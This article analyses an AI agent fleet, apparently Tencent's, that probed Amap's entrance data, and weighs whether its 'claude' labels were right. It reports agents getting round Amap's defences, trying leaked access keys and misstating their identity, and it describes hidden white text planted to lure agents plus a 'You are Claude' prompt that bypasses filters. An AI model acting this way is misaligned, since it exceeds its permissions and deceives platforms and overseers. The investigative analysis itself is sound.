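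This is not a reason to prefer Claude as the explanation, however. If GLM and Claude write similar code and the researchers still found that the fleet's programs looked like GLM's and not Claude's, they had found a difference that GLM's training did not erase. Distillation would be a bigger problem if the code had looked like Claude's, because it could then have come from Claude or from any model that had learned from Claude.

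Shared training data could also explain the double match. Hy4 and GLM may have been trained on the same public code, or on the outputs of the same third model, which could have produced similar behavior without either company copying the other.

Another reason to doubt the label, besides the code, was that a Chinese operator would probably have needed a reseller to get Claude, whereas the Chinese models known to use its name by mistake were much easier to get. Other Chinese companies had got Claude anyway, so the difficulty of access makes Claude less likely but does not rule it out.

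These points make it more likely than not that the label was wrong, but "almost certainly" is a strong phrase for such a quick comparison of short and partly copied programs. The researchers seem to have become less sure. Ten days later, Eicher and colleagues called the agents that identified as Claude "likely mistaken".

### The label in the press

The label appealed to headline writers because it put an American company's model in a story about two Chinese rivals, but not every outlet used it. Begeek's *Tencent lié à une flotte d’agents IA qui vise le service Amap* (2026), an article of 6 October from a French technology site, mentions neither the label nor Claude. It links the agents to Tencent's infrastructure, warns that the investigation is unfinished, and treats the agents' evasion of Amap's rules as the main issue. It also wrongly says that the agents asked for directions to the entrances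 of parks and hospitals, when they were trying to find out what share of visitors used each entrance.

Downing included the label in a headline for the technology site Tom's Hardware on 7 October. The headline gives the figure of 1,810 scans in one day and ends with "some runs labeled themselves 'claude'". This is accurate, and the quotation marks and lowercase "c" make it fairly clear that the word is the runs' own label, not a finding about them. But the headline leaves out the researchers' conclusion that the fleet was not Claude, even though Perez and colleagues give the number of labels and reject them in the same bullet point. It also leaves out that only about one report in nine had the label.

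The line below the headline points to Tencent's Hunyuan models instead. Someone who read only these two lines would not know which model the researchers believed was involved. Neither line alleges that Anthropic took part.

The omission mattered more than usual because Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of misusing Claude only weeks earlier. A reader who saw "Tencent" and "claude" together could easily assume that Tencent had secretly used Claude or had trained its own model on Claude's answers. The first assumption contradicts the researchers' conclusion, and the label alone does not establish the second.

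## 7 to 14 October: the researchers question the agents and test the label

On the day Tom's Hardware ran its headline, the Swarmchasers asked one of the running agents which model it was, and it replied without naming one. Other agents told the researchers that they were Claude. The full report of 14 October added two tests of how such a name gets into a tag.

### An invitation that only agents would see

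The idea of questioning the agents came from a program in one of the fleet's inboxes. The researchers found it two days after the preliminary report, according to 钛媒体's *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026). A comment in the program used the word "fleet", the researchers' own name for the agents. The researchers could not be sure who had written the comment, but it suggested that agents were reading the report about themselves.

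The researchers hid a passage in the report's web page, in white text outside the visible area. It advertised a free AI service that could operate a computer and look up Amap data. Human visitors would not see the passage, but an agent usually would get it, because agents usually read a page through a tool that extracts the text wherever it would appear on a screen.

FintecDaily reports that the team thought this was far-fetched, but by the next morning the service had ten messages. Agents asked about places such as Chengdu Zoo and Beijing World Park. One asked about Mochou Lake Park, waited 45 minutes without a reply, and then found the data in a cached copy of the page. Eicher and colleagues believe no outsider had communicated with a running fleet of rogue agents before.

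### "Which model are you?"

Eicher and colleagues published part of one conversation, which took place in Chinese on 7 October. At 22:21 UTC the researchers asked an agent which model it was and whether it was communicating with other agents. Almost seven minutes later the agent answered that it was an automated research agent and that its operator was checking how many entrance tags Amap showed for a scenic spot. It said this involved nothing sensitive.

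The reply answered neither question. The published text marks its cuts with dots, and this reply has none, so the researchers don't seem to have removed a name from it.

At 23:50 the researchers wrote again about the points the agent wanted to verify. They also asked about its computing environment and suggested two standard commands, one that describes the operating system and one that lists running programs. The agent confirmed that there were six tags, which matched what it had found through another channel. It wrote that it was in a restricted "Tencent hysandbox" and reached the internet only through a proxy that intercepts traffic. For security reasons, it would not give details of its processes or network settings.

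The list of programs would have been the most useful part for identifying the agent, because it might have included the harness's name if the harness was running inside the sandbox. The researchers could then have seen whether it was Claude Code. That would not have identified the model, because Claude Code also works with other companies' models.

Other agents said more, but they contradicted one another. According to 钛媒体, some said they were Anthropic's Claude and some said they were running in Claude Code. Some said they were doing a benchmark, while others denied it. FintecDaily implies that the agents in general insisted they were Claude, but 钛媒体 attributes the claim only to some.

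One agent wrote that it was a single session and not the fleet the researchers were investigating. It could have been part of the fleet and still have answered honestly. The researchers had found no sign that the agents communicated, and an agent that can't see the others has no way of knowing they exist.

The denial could also have been true. Any agent that fetched the page could read the invitation, including a copy of Claude whose user had asked for a summary of the report. Such an agent could truthfully say that it was Claude, running in Claude Code, and had nothing to do with the fleet. Most of the requests probably did come from the fleet, since an outside agent would have had little reason to ask about the gates of Chengdu Zoo. But a message claiming to be from Claude is weak evidence of the fleet's model unless the researchers could tie that particular message to the fleet.

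The messages make it more likely that at least some of the "claude" tags were self-descriptions. A run could have copied the tag from another program without meaning anything by it, but an agent that writes in a full sentence that it is Claude is describing itself.

The messages are much weaker evidence that the description was right. A model that had learned the wrong name in training, or got it from its harness, would probably use it in both tags and messages, so the two would not be independent evidence.

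### The Claude agent on the researchers' side

The researchers ran their side of the service together with a Claude agent. Language models readily pick up words from the text they are given, so if the Claude agent had mentioned its name in a reply, an agent that received it might have started using the name too.

This cannot explain the original labels. The first appeared on 30 September, a week before the published conversation, and nearly all of the 211 in the first count came before even the preliminary report. The Claude agent could have influenced only what agents wrote after they contacted the service, and the fleet's last traces date from 8 October.

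The web page is a more likely source of contamination. An agent that found the invitation there had just fetched a report about runs that called themselves Claude. However, Perez and colleagues wrote on the same page that the fleet was not Claude and that its code matched Hy4 and GLM. An agent that took its identity from the report's conclusion would have called itself Hy4 or GLM.

The agents that said "Claude" were therefore either repeating the claim that the report rejected or using a name from somewhere else. The second seems more likely because the first labels are older than the page.

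The researchers' question, "Which model are you?", was well worded because it did not suggest an answer. Earlier surveys had found that some models answer yes to "Are you Claude?" regardless of who made them.

### When Claude puts its name in a tag

Eicher and colleagues devote a section of the full report to the agents that identified as Claude, and conclude that these agents were "likely mistaken". In one of the section's two tests, the researchers found that when Claude has already named itself during a conversation, it also uses the name in its tags.

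This makes sense because what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. Suppose an agent begins a task by writing "I'm Claude, and I'll look up the zoo's entrances." Twenty steps later, it needs a tag to help it find its own submission. With that first sentence still in its context, "claude" is an obvious choice. If it had begun with "I'll look up the zoo's entrances", it might have written "zoo-test-1" instead.

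The finding helps explain why the labels were so uneven. Two runs of the same model on the same kind of task could be labelled differently just because the model had happened to introduce itself in only one of them.

However, the test does not support the conclusion that the agents were mistaken. If Claude never put its name in tags, the labels would be strong evidence that another model wrote them. But the test showed that Claude does produce similar tags under the right conditions, which rules out that argument. Taken alone, this result makes Claude slightly more likely to have written the labels.

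A test of Claude also can't show what another model would do. GLM might well put "claude" in a tag after calling itself Claude. The habit is not unique to Claude, since the agents in the United Nations case, which very probably came from OpenAI, had put "CHATGPT" in their tags. But the inference about GLM assumes that a model would treat a wrong name the same way as a right one.

It is also unclear why an agent looking up zoo entrances would output its name. It might routinely introduce itself, or its instructions might mention the name. A name in the instructions could also end up in a tag without the model having output it, which is not the route described in the finding.

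### Which models call themselves Claude

The other test compares which models call themselves Claude. According to 钛媒体's account of the full report, models other than Claude do this, as earlier surveys had also found. The label's value as evidence depends on how often each candidate model would use the name.

In another invented example, Claude calls itself Claude in 95 out of 100 runs, model A calls itself Claude in 50, and model B in one. A "claude" label is then 95 times as likely on a Claude run as on a model B run, but less than twice as likely as on a model A run. If an investigator already thought model A was five times as likely as Claude to be the model used, perhaps because a Chinese company could get it more easily, model A would still be more than twice as likely after the label.

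This kind of comparison is therefore most useful for ruling models out. A model that never calls itself Claude under the fleet's conditions is unlikely to have produced the labelled runs. If several models do call themselves Claude, the comparison can't show which of them was running in Tencent's sandbox, and it can't rule out Claude itself.

The conditions also have to be similar. In the earlier surveys, the language of the question affected which name a model gave, and the published conversation with the fleet was in Chinese.

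Even a good match would leave a gap between the two tests. For GLM to have written the labels, it would have to call itself Claude during a run and then put that name in a tag. The comparison of models addresses the first step, but the finding about tags addresses the second step for Claude, not GLM.

### A harness that supplies the name

According to 钛媒体, the researchers also said the harness might have contained the instruction "you are Claude Code". In that case the label might not be evidence of how the model was trained, because many models would use the name if told to. A model that never calls itself Claude in an ordinary test could do so with that instruction, and the comparison would wrongly rule it out.

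Antipov (2026), in *Секретный промпт превращает китайский ИИ в честного американского диссидента*, reports that telling leading Chinese models "You are Claude" can bypass their political filters as well as change the name they give. A model with this instruction may take on some of Claude's other behaviour, so an agent that sounds like Claude may be a different model.

Some agents said they were running in Claude Code, which fits this explanation well but doesn't prove it, because a model trained on Claude Code transcripts might name the harness from memory.

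钛媒体 reports that only about 19% of the tags contained "claude". This is higher than the 11% of scan reports on 4 October, probably because many reports had no tag. The low share is weak evidence against a shared instruction, even though such an instruction should have affected the whole fleet. An agent can know its name without using it in a tag, as the finding about Claude suggests, and the operator may have used more than one harness.

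### From "almost certainly not" to "likely mistaken"

In the preliminary report, Perez and colleagues had called the fleet "almost certainly not Claude". "Likely mistaken" is weaker, and it describes only the agents that identified as Claude rather than the whole fleet. If a tenth of the agents had been Claude and the rest GLM, the earlier description would have been mostly right, yet the agents that identified as Claude could all have been correct.

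The researchers' word "mistaken" fits the evidence better than the claim in some of the press that the agents were lying. FintecDaily, for example, calls the label a deliberate false statement of identity and a sign of strategic disguise. But a model can lie about its name only if it has some idea of the right one, and nothing in the evidence shows that these agents did. The labels also began in tags that the agents wrote for their own use, where a false name would have gained them nothing.

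The new evidence that arrived between the two reports was mixed. The finding about tags removed a possible argument against the agents being Claude, while the comparison of models made a mistake more plausible. The agents' messages showed that some of them described themselves as Claude, but not whether they were right.

观察者网 reports that a person close to Tencent told the researchers the agents were testing third-party models and were not based on Hunyuan. *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图* (岳, 2026) also cites an informed source, possibly the same person, who confirmed the situation.

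If the account is true, Hy4 was not running, although it was one of the two models that the fleet's code had seemed to match. That comparison was the main reason for the words "almost certainly". "Third-party models" could also include Claude. Anyone who believed the source therefore had good reason to be less certain that the label was wrong, even without new evidence that Claude was involved.

But some of the change probably comes from more careful wording rather than the new evidence. The researchers had ten more days to work on the full report, and they also softened their claims about Hunyuan and the time zone in it.

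"Likely mistaken" is the better judgement of the label. Several other models were known to use Claude's name, and a Chinese company could get most of them more easily than Claude, but none of the new evidence ruled Claude out.

### What the researchers still did not know

钛媒体 lists the model's identity among the questions still open after the full report. The researchers had sent Tencent questions but had received no formal answer when they published.

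One of these questions was about the agents' instructions. Several agents had stressed that they were only checking public data, and the researchers suspected that this came from a system prompt. Other agents in the fleet had tried access keys a company had accidentally leaked, so the assurance did not reliably describe what the fleet did.

The same prompt could settle part of the argument about the label. If it identified the agents as Claude Code, the harness would be enough to explain the name. If it named no model or harness, the name more likely came from the model itself, which would then be either Claude or a model that mistakes itself for Claude.

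It was also unclear whether the agents all ran on one model. Eicher and colleagues write that the agents behaved alike because of their shared goals and "presumably shared architectures", but an evaluation often gives the same questions to several models. The fleet's inboxes contained traces of a task involving a cancer statistics website, so the agents' work was not limited to Amap.

The researchers suspected a connection with Hy-LifeSearch, an internal Tencent search benchmark. Tencent had listed it in the documentation for a preview of Hy4 in late August but had not published its contents. A connection might suggest that the agents ran on a Hunyuan model but would not establish it, because developers usually run competitors' models on their benchmarks too. Even if the Amap questions came from Hy-LifeSearch, the agents answering them could have been running on Hy4, GLM, Claude or several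 models in turn.

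## From 14 October: Tencent's account and the explanations that remain

A person close to Tencent explained the study to the Swarmchasers, who included the account in their full report of 14 October. Tencent issued its own statement two days later, and neither account included the name of a model.

### What the insider and the company said

观察者网 gives the insider's account more fully. The person, who had direct knowledge of the matter, told the researchers that a Tencent evaluation team had run a temporary study of how well third-party AI models browse the web and answer questions. The team works separately from the one that develops Hunyuan, and its agents did not use Hunyuan models. The person said that the study had ended and that an internal review had found no sign that the agents had coordinated against a particular platform or broken into outside systems.

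The traces fit this description fairly well. 钛媒体 points out that each run looked up only one place, the whole fleet covered only 216, and some of its programs accepted 30-day-old cached pages. A company that wanted Amap's data for commercial reasons would presumably want much more data, and fresher data.

According to The Straits Times, Tencent Hunyuan wrote on X that the activity came from evaluations of third-party models, not its own. It said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination and was strengthening its network access controls and its monitoring of agents. Tencent appears to be the first major Chinese company to acknowledge an incident of this kind.

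Press reports garbled some of this. IT之家's *腾讯云回应AI智能体"越狱"探测高德地图* (2026) attributes the statement to Tencent Cloud and dates it to 17 October. *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？腾讯回应* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 新京报, attributes it to Hunyuan but reports that the activity did not come from Tencent Cloud, which would contradict the investigation's best-supported finding. This is probably a slip, because the other accounts have "Hunyuan" where it has "Tencent Cloud".

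*Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026), a TechRadar article of 20 October, takes its title from Tencent's English wording. The rest of the headline says Tencent admitted to more than 2,600 attempts to get past Amap's defences. That number is the researchers' count, and Tencent's statement, as printed by 钛媒体, contains no figures.

Tencent's admission that it was responsible for the agents is easier to believe than its denial about Hunyuan. The admission was embarrassing, and the company could have blamed an unnamed cloud customer instead, because the researchers had not proved that Tencent operated the agents. Tencent had nothing to lose by making the denial, and outsiders cannot check it. The insider said the same thing two days earlier, but may have been speaking with the company's approval, in which case the insider's account does not independently support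 Tencent's.

### What Tencent left out

Tencent did not name the models, which is the biggest omission in its statement. It also did not disclose how many there were, whether they ran on its own machines or someone else's, or what harness and instructions the agents had. Nor did it mention the "claude" labels.

This silence is weak evidence of which models Tencent tested, because the company had reasons to keep quiet whichever they were. Naming GLM would have embarrassed Zhipu over something that happened in Tencent's own sandbox, and naming Claude would have raised the question of how Tencent got access to it.

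The denial is also slightly ambiguous, because "Hunyuan" names both a unit and a family of models. In 钛媒体's Chinese version, the activity did not come from "Tencent Hunyuan", which could mean only that a different unit was responsible. The Straits Times uses the more specific "Hunyuan models". The insider ruled out both the unit and the models, so the ambiguity matters only if the insider's account is in doubt.

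钛媒体 argues that if the models were third-party, the study was mainly a test of Tencent's sandbox, since Hunyuan's newer training methods need agents to practise in realistic environments. This is speculation, and it conflicts with the insider's description of a study of browsing and question answering. If it were right, the choice of model would hardly matter, and the team would probably pick whatever was cheap and easy to get, which would make Claude less likely.

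The best public clue to which models Tencent tests comes from July, when it released its Hy3 model and published tables comparing Hy3 with other companies' models. 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026) lists GLM-5.2, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen-3.7 Max, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 among them. The tables include several tests of web search, which is close to what the Amap agents were doing.

Tencent may not have run every model in a table like this, because companies often copy rivals' scores from the rivals' announcements, which is especially plausible for Claude. But one of the tests, a financial modelling benchmark called Hy-FinModelBench, is internal to Tencent, and on it Hy3 scored about the same as GLM-5.2. Zhipu could hardly have published a score on a test it did not have, so Tencent had most likely run GLM-5.2 itself. The insider's evaluation team is separate from the team behind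 these tables but belongs to the same company.

### What the account changes

If Tencent's account is true, the model could have been GLM or Claude, which are both third-party models to Tencent, but not Hy4.

Tencent's account also removes the suspicion, encouraged by the labels, that Tencent had trained a model of its own on Claude's answers and that the model had picked up the name. According to the account, somebody else's model wrote the labels, so they are not evidence of how Tencent trains Hunyuan.

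Anyone who rejects Tencent's account has reason to consider Hy4 again. The sandbox's name and the possible link to a benchmark in Hy4's documentation would then matter more.

### Claude wrote the labelled runs

The simplest explanation is that the labels were right. The agents themselves proposed this, but none of the people who investigated the fleet did, and the Swarmchasers judged it unlikely. The explanation is an inference from Tencent's phrase "third-party models".

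The main obstacle to Tencent using Claude directly is that Anthropic does not sell it in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by firms from an excluded country, so a foreign subsidiary of Tencent could not simply have opened an account. If Tencent did use Claude directly, it most likely broke Anthropic's terms, probably with the help of a reseller.

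Terms of service alone do not stop anyone, as Anthropic's complaints about other Chinese laboratories show. But those laboratories wanted training data for their main products, which was worth a lot of trouble and some risk. There was less to gain from a temporary study of web browsing. However, a comparison of browsing ability is more useful if it includes the strongest models, and Tencent had already included Claude in its July tables.

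Tencent's evaluation team could also have tested Claude without knowing it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's service was secretly forwarding some requests from coding harnesses to Claude in July. If Tencent's team tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through that service in a coding harness, Claude could have produced some of the runs that Tencent recorded as DeepSeek's. Tencent's statement would then be sincere, and the "claude" labels would be correct.

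This too is an inference. It requires that Tencent used the other company's service rather than its own copy of the model, and that the forwarding continued, or started again, after Anthropic exposed it. It would explain the patchy labels, since only some of the requests would go to Claude, but nearly every other explanation can account for them too.

Tencent's absence from Anthropic's accusations does not help show whether Claude wrote the programs. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company had identified by then, and the fleet first scanned Amap on 28 September. Anthropic could probably settle the question. If Claude wrote the programs, they passed through Anthropic's systems or those of a cloud company that hosts Claude, and requests full of code for reading Amap's entrance shares should be easy to recognise.

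The fleet's behaviour also does not show whether the agents were Claude or one of the other candidates. 钛媒体 contrasts these agents, which mostly went around obstacles, with the more violent methods of agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its main example for Anthropic is a security test in which Claude uploaded malicious packages to PyPI, a public library of Python software. But that test was about hacking, so such behaviour is not surprising there.

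The same article describes milder incidents from an Anthropic report of 9 October. Claude had taken access tokens from configuration files that websites send to the browser, and had used link shorteners to get around a limit on URL length. The Amap agents also sought tokens and used outside services to do what their own tools could not. In these respects they look much like Claude, but they also look like the OpenAI agents on the United Nations site, so the resemblance is very weak evidence that they were Claude.

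That leaves the code comparison as the main direct evidence that the runs did not use Claude. Tencent's account implies that the comparison was wrong about Hy4, so it deserves less trust than it did on 4 October and is no longer enough to rule Claude out.

### Another model believed it was Claude

The Swarmchasers' own explanation is that the agents mistakenly identified themselves as Claude. This requires a model that Tencent could easily get and that sometimes calls itself Claude. At least two models meet both conditions. GLM 5.2 called itself Claude in June, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so all three times that The Stochastic Parrot asked. Both are in Tencent's July tables.

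GLM is the better candidate of the two. The fleet's code resembled GLM's, Tencent had probably run GLM-5.2 on an internal test only months before, and the name also points to GLM. These three pieces of evidence are independent, so their agreement is notable. The code resemblance is the weakest of the three, for the reasons that apply to the whole comparison.

If this explanation is right, the same model would also write "claude" in its tags when someone else ran it on a similar task. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by giving GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro fifty questions about zoo entrances, with a harness that names no model, and counting the tags that say "claude". Finding none from either model would cast serious doubt on the explanation, while finding "claude" in a fifth of GLM's tags would strongly support it.

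For now, there is good evidence that such models give the wrong name when asked who they are, but much less evidence that they do so without being asked in the middle of a long task.

The agent's avoidance of the question on 7 October does little to show whether it was Claude or sincerely but wrongly believed that it was. It had no obvious reason to hide the answer in either case.

### The harness supplied the name

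The Swarmchasers also raised the possibility that the harness contained the words "you are Claude Code". Tencent's account makes this more plausible. A model's score on a browsing test also depends on its tools and instructions, so an evaluation team has good reason to run every model in the same harness. Claude Code would have been a natural choice. This is an inference, since Tencent has not described its set-up.

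Only about a fifth of the tags were labelled, which is weak evidence against an instruction that every run shared. The conversations also fit this explanation poorly. An agent with the standard instructions for Claude Code, a programming tool, might be expected to call itself a coding assistant, but the agent in the published exchange called itself an automated research agent and wrote about its operator. According to 钛媒体, all the agents knew they were in a sandbox, but some thought they were in an evaluation and others thought they were answering a user's question. The instructions therefore probably did not explain the purpose of the work, but they could still have included a name.

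In a version of this explanation that none of the sources mentions, the agent took the word "claude" from the name of a folder or job. Software that tests several models has to keep their results apart, and it often does so by putting the model's name there. An agent that saw a folder called "claude-test" in its sandbox could easily have reused the word in a tag. The name would still have come from the set-up, but this time it would probably be correct, because Tencent's team would have chosen it to keep track of which model was which.

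The tags might help to tell these explanations apart, because a name the model comes up with should vary more than one copied from a folder, which should have the same spelling and position each time. It would be worth sorting the labelled tags by format, one run at a time, and leaving out those that came with copied programs.

If a harness supplied the name, the label would be nearly worthless as evidence of which model ran. The model could still have been Claude, since that is the model people most often run in Claude Code.

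### The name was a disguise

FintecDaily is the main proponent of the idea that the agents used the name to hide what they were. The idea is not absurd, because agents do deceive people. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), published two days after the fleet's first scans, describes a case in which agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities. The Straits Times also cites research in which Chinese agents misrepresented their identity.

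That shows such models can lie, but a disguise should appear where the people it is meant to fool will see it, and the rest of the agent's behaviour should support it. The "claude" labels were in tags that mainly helped the agents find their own results, and about four in five tags did not have the label.

The best place to look for evidence of a disguise is the agents' conversations with the researchers, because there the agents did have an audience. In the published exchange, the researchers asked the agent which model it was, and it named none. When they asked about its computing environment, it said it was in a Tencent sandbox. This is the opposite of what would be expected if it were posing as Claude. Other agents did claim to be Claude, and one or more of them could have been lying, but by then the labels had been there for a week.

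The weakest explanation is that the operator planted the name as a disguise. No source suggests this, and it makes little sense because the proxy's name and the Hong Kong addresses still pointed to Tencent.

### More than one model

Tencent and the insider both referred to third-party models in the plural, so the fleet may have run several models, only one of which used the label. This is also an inference, but it follows naturally from Tencent's account.

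A mixture of models would easily explain why most of the tags had no "claude" in them. If the team tested five models, gave each the same amount of work, and one of them always used the name, about 20% of the tags would contain it. The actual figure is about 19%. But a single model that used the name one time in five would produce the same result, as would two models that each used it half the time alongside three that never did.

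A mixture would also weaken the code comparison as evidence against Claude, unless the labelled programs on their own still looked like GLM's.

The timing of the runs does not show whether more than one model was involved. When the fleet resumed on 5 October after an eight-hour break, it went back mostly to places it had worked on before without finishing, according to Perez and colleagues, and only four places were new. One set of agents retrying its failures could have produced this pattern, but a second model starting the same test from the beginning would have produced nearly the same one. Almost every earlier place was still unfinished, since the researchers knew of only two for which a run had got the answer by then.

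One of the first new programs after the break was a near-copy of one that had worked the day before. This is not decisive either, because the earlier program was public on urlquery, where any model could have found it.

A better test would compare labelled and unlabelled runs on the same place. Because the task would be identical, any consistent difference in how the programs are written would more likely come from the model. If the labelled programs differed from the rest in the same way at dozens of places, that would suggest the runs used different models. If there were no such difference, the labels were probably added occasionally by one model, or by several very similar ones.

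### How much a label should count

Bayes' rule shows how much a "claude" label should change someone's mind about which model was used. The probability of each candidate model after the label is its probability before the label times the probability that it would produce such a label, divided by the sum of these products for all the candidates.

The numbers in this example are assumptions, and no one has measured them for this fleet. Suppose that, before the labels are considered, a run has a 10% chance of coming from Claude, a 30% chance of coming from a model that often calls itself Claude, and a 60% chance of coming from something else. Suppose also that the "claude" label would appear on 40% of Claude's runs, 20% of the second model's, and 1% of the rest.

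| Model behind the run | Chance before the label | How often it uses the label | Product | Chance after the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10% | 40% | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| A model that often calls itself Claude | 30% | 20% | 6.0% | 56.6% |
| Any other model | 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 5.7% |

The label raises the probability of Claude from 10% to about 38%, but a different model that mistakenly identifies itself as Claude is still more likely. If that explanation were excluded and its 30% redistributed among the others, the same label would raise the probability of Claude to about 82%. Most of the label's apparent weight as evidence therefore depends on assuming that other models identify themselves correctly.

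The label is even weaker evidence if the harness's instructions might have identified every model as Claude. Suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that they did, and that any model would then label 40% of its runs "claude". The confused model's overall labelling rate rises to 24% and the other models' rate to 8.8%, so the chance that the model was Claude, given the label, falls to about 24%.

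The starting probability matters just as much. Someone who thinks a Chinese evaluation team would almost never bother to get Claude might start at 1% instead of 10%. If the confused model stays at 30% and there is no instruction in the harness, that person should end up at about 6%.

Many of the 211 labelled reports may come from the same run or from copied programs, so it would be a mistake to repeat the calculation for each one and conclude that Claude is almost certain. The unlabelled runs also have to be counted. With the rates in the table, a labelled run doubles the odds of Claude against the confused model, but an unlabelled run cuts them by a quarter, because Claude would leave 60% of its runs unlabelled and the confused model 80%.

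Suppose a single model ran the whole fleet and one run in five had the label. Each group of one labelled and four unlabelled runs multiplies the odds that the model was Claude by 2 × 0.75⁴, or about 0.63. The evidence then favours the confused model, and more runs in the same proportion would favour it more strongly.

But if Claude labels only 20% of its runs and the confused model 5%, the same five runs roughly double the odds of Claude. The result depends on how often each model would use the name in Tencent's harness, which can't be measured properly without the harness.
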